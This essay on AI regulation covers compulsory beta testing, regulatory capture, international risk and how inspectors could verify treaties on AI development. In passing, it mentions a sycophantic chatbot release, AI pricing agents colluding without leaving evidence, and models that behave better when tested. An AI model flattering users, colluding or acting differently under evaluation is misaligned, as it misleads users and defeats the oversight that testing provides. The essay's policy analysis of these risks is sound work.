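Some dangers appear only when people use a product. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes compulsory beta testing for products whose harm to outsiders is uncertain and whose developers are more optimistic than the regulator. The developer first releases the product to a limited group of users, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a full release or make the developer withdraw the product.

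Making the developer liable for any harm would not be enough. Suppose a product would earn 100 but might do 1,000 of damage to the public. The regulator puts the chance of this at 20%, so it expects 200 of damage and thinks the product should stay off the market. The developer honestly believes the chance is 5%. Even if it had to pay for all the damage and had the money to do so, it would expect to pay only 50 and would release the product.

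A tax paid in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm, is exactly right only if it accounts for how worried the developer is, because developers suffer some of the harm themselves. A worried developer needs less discouragement and should pay a lower tax, so every developer would claim to be worried. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes.

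The best size for the test in this model is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

or κ, if the formula gives a larger number.

- N is the number of people who might eventually use the product.
- κ is the number of testers who would be certain to reveal how harmful it is.
- α, between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning this grows with the size of the test. With m testers, the chance is (m/κ)^α.
- Λ compares benefit with cost. It is the expected gain per person from making a better-informed decision later, weighted by how much the future matters, divided by the expected net harm now from each additional tester.

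Suppose N is 100 million, κ is 1 million and α is 0.5. If the regulator estimates Λ at 0.008, the best test has 160,000 users and a 40% chance of revealing the danger. A developer that ignored most of the harm to outsiders might put Λ at 0.016 and want a test with 640,000 users. Companies that choose the size of their own staged releases will therefore tend to make them too large. If the test reveals nothing, the regulator keeps the product off the market, because it still expects the product to do more harm than good.

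Developers already release some models in stages. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of what their model predicts. Under their rule, the regulator would instead set the size of the first stage and decide whether there should be a second. Neither the EU nor California makes developers wait for such approval. EU countries do have to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI products under supervision. More than 50 financial regulators have also used sandboxes, following an example Britain set in 2015.

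The test is useful only if the developer can withdraw the product afterwards. If a release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is simply to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. This is a problem for open-weight AI models, since nobody can recall the copies. A developer could first offer an AI model through its own servers, where it can switch the model off, and publish the weights only if this trial goes well.

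Beta testing would have suited the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, whose problems became clear within days. In the model, regulation matters even more when a product harms its own users in ways they overlook, because they keep paying full price. Testing is less suited to rare disasters. A failure that affects one user in ten million would probably not appear among 160,000 testers, and a crash caused by millions of interacting agents could not happen in a small trial.

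Guerreiro and colleagues also treat the regulator's beliefs as correct in their model. An overly pessimistic regulator would keep useful products off the market, and the people who would have benefited might never know. The researchers accept that their approach is less attractive when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and courts can make developers pay for the harm.

### Slow laws, large companies and small ones

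AI changes faster than most legislation. Illinois passed its audit requirement in July 2026, but the audits will not begin until 2028. Open-weight models have recently taken three to seven months to catch up with closed ones, so the abilities of the best models in July 2026 could be freely available well before the first audit. Amodei cites Mythos Preview as an example of how quickly the situation can change, arguing that it showed AI models to be tools of national strategic importance.

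Bengio and colleagues say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" over when to act. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but the public may be exposed to serious harm if lawmakers wait for conclusive evidence. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, for example, could become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by putting the goal in the statute and leaving the tests to an agency that can update them. The EU does some of this through a code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. But companies have more opportunities to influence an agency's technical rules, which few members of the public follow. Guerreiro and colleagues call this kind of capture a significant risk, though their model leaves it out.

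Even Karpf, who objects to Amodei designing the rules, wants regulation and considers an unregulated race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The main duties in the American state laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the laws are not an obvious case of large companies shutting out small ones. The greater danger of capture is that each of those large companies writes its own safety framework.

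The threshold matters because many of the costs of compliance are fixed. If audits, paperwork and lawyers cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $60 billion would spend about 0.02% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend a tenth. A law without a threshold could therefore reduce competition, but a threshold also exempts small companies that build dangerous models. Lawmakers could instead apply the strictest tests to any model with dangerous abilities, and pay for the tests when the developer is small.

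*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues against proposals to let companies deploy AI gradually and punish those that cause harm. It says that regulators can punish only what they can detect, and that its pricing agents left no usable evidence of collusion. This is a good argument for testing before release wherever results are hard to check, but a weaker one for products whose failures are visible and cheap to repair.

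### When the careless company is abroad

A government can regulate any company that sells in its country, but it cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that criminals everywhere can use. Protection against such models is an international public good. If no developer releases a model that helps terrorists make a virus, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to help.

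In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island whose residents each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so everyone's safety depends on the height of the lowest dyke. If nine dykes are five metres high and the tenth is two metres, raising the nine achieves nothing. AI safety is most like this when people who want to misuse AI can easily switch to the least careful supplier, so the last few percent of the market can matter a great deal.

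Each developer that takes more care reduces the total risk of an accident, even if others do not. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a global disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If a law cuts the risk at nine of them to 0.1%, the total falls to 1.9%, even though the tenth has changed nothing. The tenth now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. If it responded by rushing and its risk rose to 5%, the total would be 5.9%, which would undo about half of the improvement.

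National rules can therefore be worth having without a treaty, but their value depends on how foreign rivals respond. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones would continue, and "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop". By September, however, he was proposing negotiations.

### Amodei's levels of agreement and what inspectors could check

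In the September essay, Amodei listed several levels of international agreement, starting with the most feasible. ABC News describes them as a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses", such as making biological weapons; tests of new models before release, possibly by a global standards body; and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The table roughly assesses how well inspectors could enforce each.

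| Agreement | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses | Whether models on sale refuse to help with biological weapons | A government using its own model in a secret laboratory |
| Tests before release | Whether a new model passes, and whether the published weights are the ones they tested | Models that stay inside a company or an army, and models that behave better during tests |
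| Speed limit on self-improvement | The number of chips in large data centres and how much power they use | What the chips are computing, and new methods that get more from the same chips |

A ban on using AI for bioterrorism would be the hardest to verify but might need the least verification, because most governments have little to gain from letting AI help people make a virus that could kill people in their own country. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that this was the one agreement Amodei thought China would probably sign. Governments are harder to trust about their own weapons programmes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme.

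A similar ban on hacking would be much harder to negotiate because governments want to use AI for it. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A country is unlikely to give up a weapon it is using unless it is confident that its rivals have done the same.

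Tests before release would suit products sold across borders. An importing country could refuse any model that failed, much as countries refuse unsafe food. For open-weight models, an inspector could check that the published file is the one tested by comparing the two files' digital fingerprints. For models that run on a company's own servers, the inspector would need continuing access, since the company could change the model after the test. Governments would also have to agree on who writes the tests, but a good test of whether a model can help with weapons contains information that is dangerous to share with a rival.

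### Could anyone verify a speed limit?

Amodei compares a speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side enough to deter an attack. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also draws on the nuclear precedent and argues that verification technology would let the two countries slow down without having to trust each other.

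Missile silos were in one respect easier to verify than data centres, because satellites could count them and they could not be turned into something else overnight. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model from one day to the next, and it looks much the same from above. Inspectors would need equipment inside the building that recorded what kind of work the chips were doing without revealing either country's secrets.

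An international agreement on AI is easier to monitor because advanced AI needs so many chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, for an agreement that would start with the US and China. According to the summary, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

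According to the proposal, a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones. That seems right unless the declared projects stopped or slowed a great deal, which would give a small secret project time to catch up. The remaining 1% is also substantial. If the world had 20 million advanced AI chips, 1% would be 200,000, twice as many as xAI's giant Memphis data centre had when it opened in 2024. Chips scattered among thousands of owners would be hard to use together, but a government could gather some of them.

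Inspectors who count chips also learn little about how efficiently a developer uses them. Anthropic and METR found it hard to agree on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, even though METR's staff had access to internal evidence. Chinese and American inspectors would have far less access to laboratories in each other's countries. An international limit would therefore have to rely mostly on computing power, with a margin for better methods that inspectors could not see.

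Kokotajlo's proposal also tries to remove the advantage of breaking the agreement. Computing hardware built under the agreement could include a switch that lets the other side destroy it if the deal collapses. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres in a third country, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a war. In terms of the two-company game, either measure would remove most of the gain from cheating. But few governments would give a rival a switch that could also disable services their hospitals and banks rely on, and hackers would try to seize it.

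Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further than a speed limit. They propose that a coalition led by the US and China halt dangerous advances by restricting the scale of AI training and some kinds of research, while people keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to their plan too, because the two sides do not trust each other. A halt would probably be easier for inspectors to check than a speed limit, since any very large training run would be a breach. But it would demand a much greater sacrifice, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

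By late 2026, the US and Chinese governments had taken only small steps. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the US use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Work on verification could be useful even if no agreement follows soon, because tested inspection equipment would shorten later negotiations.

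### How long could the US slow down alone?

According to Shultz, Amodei wants any slowdown among American companies to be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries. He fears that if they slowed down by more than that, unrestrained Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding, or give China military dominance.

This limit conflicts with another part of the plan. Amodei hopes that slowing down would give safety research an extra year or two, but most estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models three to seven months behind. Even if American developers used up their entire lead, they would gain well under a year. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slow Chinese developers down.

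Amodei favours both. He would stop selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, prevent Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models, and tighten security at AI companies. Shultz objects that this hostility makes it harder to cooperate with the country whose cooperation matters most, and that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control of AI. The objection has some force, since a country has little reason to accept a delay if it expects its rival to take advantage of it. But a larger American lead would leave more room to slow down, and the US could offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for concessions.

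### Slowing down or checking more

Catalini, Hui and Wu, whose model compares the cost of doing work with the cost of checking it, think trying to slow automation is futile. They want governments to expand society's ability to check what AI does. This has a practical advantage over limiting the speed of automation, because a country can train more experts, pay for better testing tools and require reliable records without its rivals' cooperation.

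Their own model shows how hard it might be for checking to keep up. In the earlier example, a 25% rise in computing power increased the harm from unchecked work from 5 to 7.5. To bring it back to 5, companies would have to raise the amount they are willing to spend on checking each task by half, from 2 to 3. After another 25% rise, they would have to raise it again, to 3.4. Experts take years to train, so the supply of checking may not grow this quickly even if the money is available. A slower pace would give it time to catch up.

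More checking would help most with ordinary work, such as contracts and software, where the country that pays for the checks also gets much of the benefit. It would help less against a foreign model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because that person has no reason to get the work checked. To guard against such misuse, a government needs either an agreement that covers the foreign developer or defences that work without one, such as vaccines and secure software.
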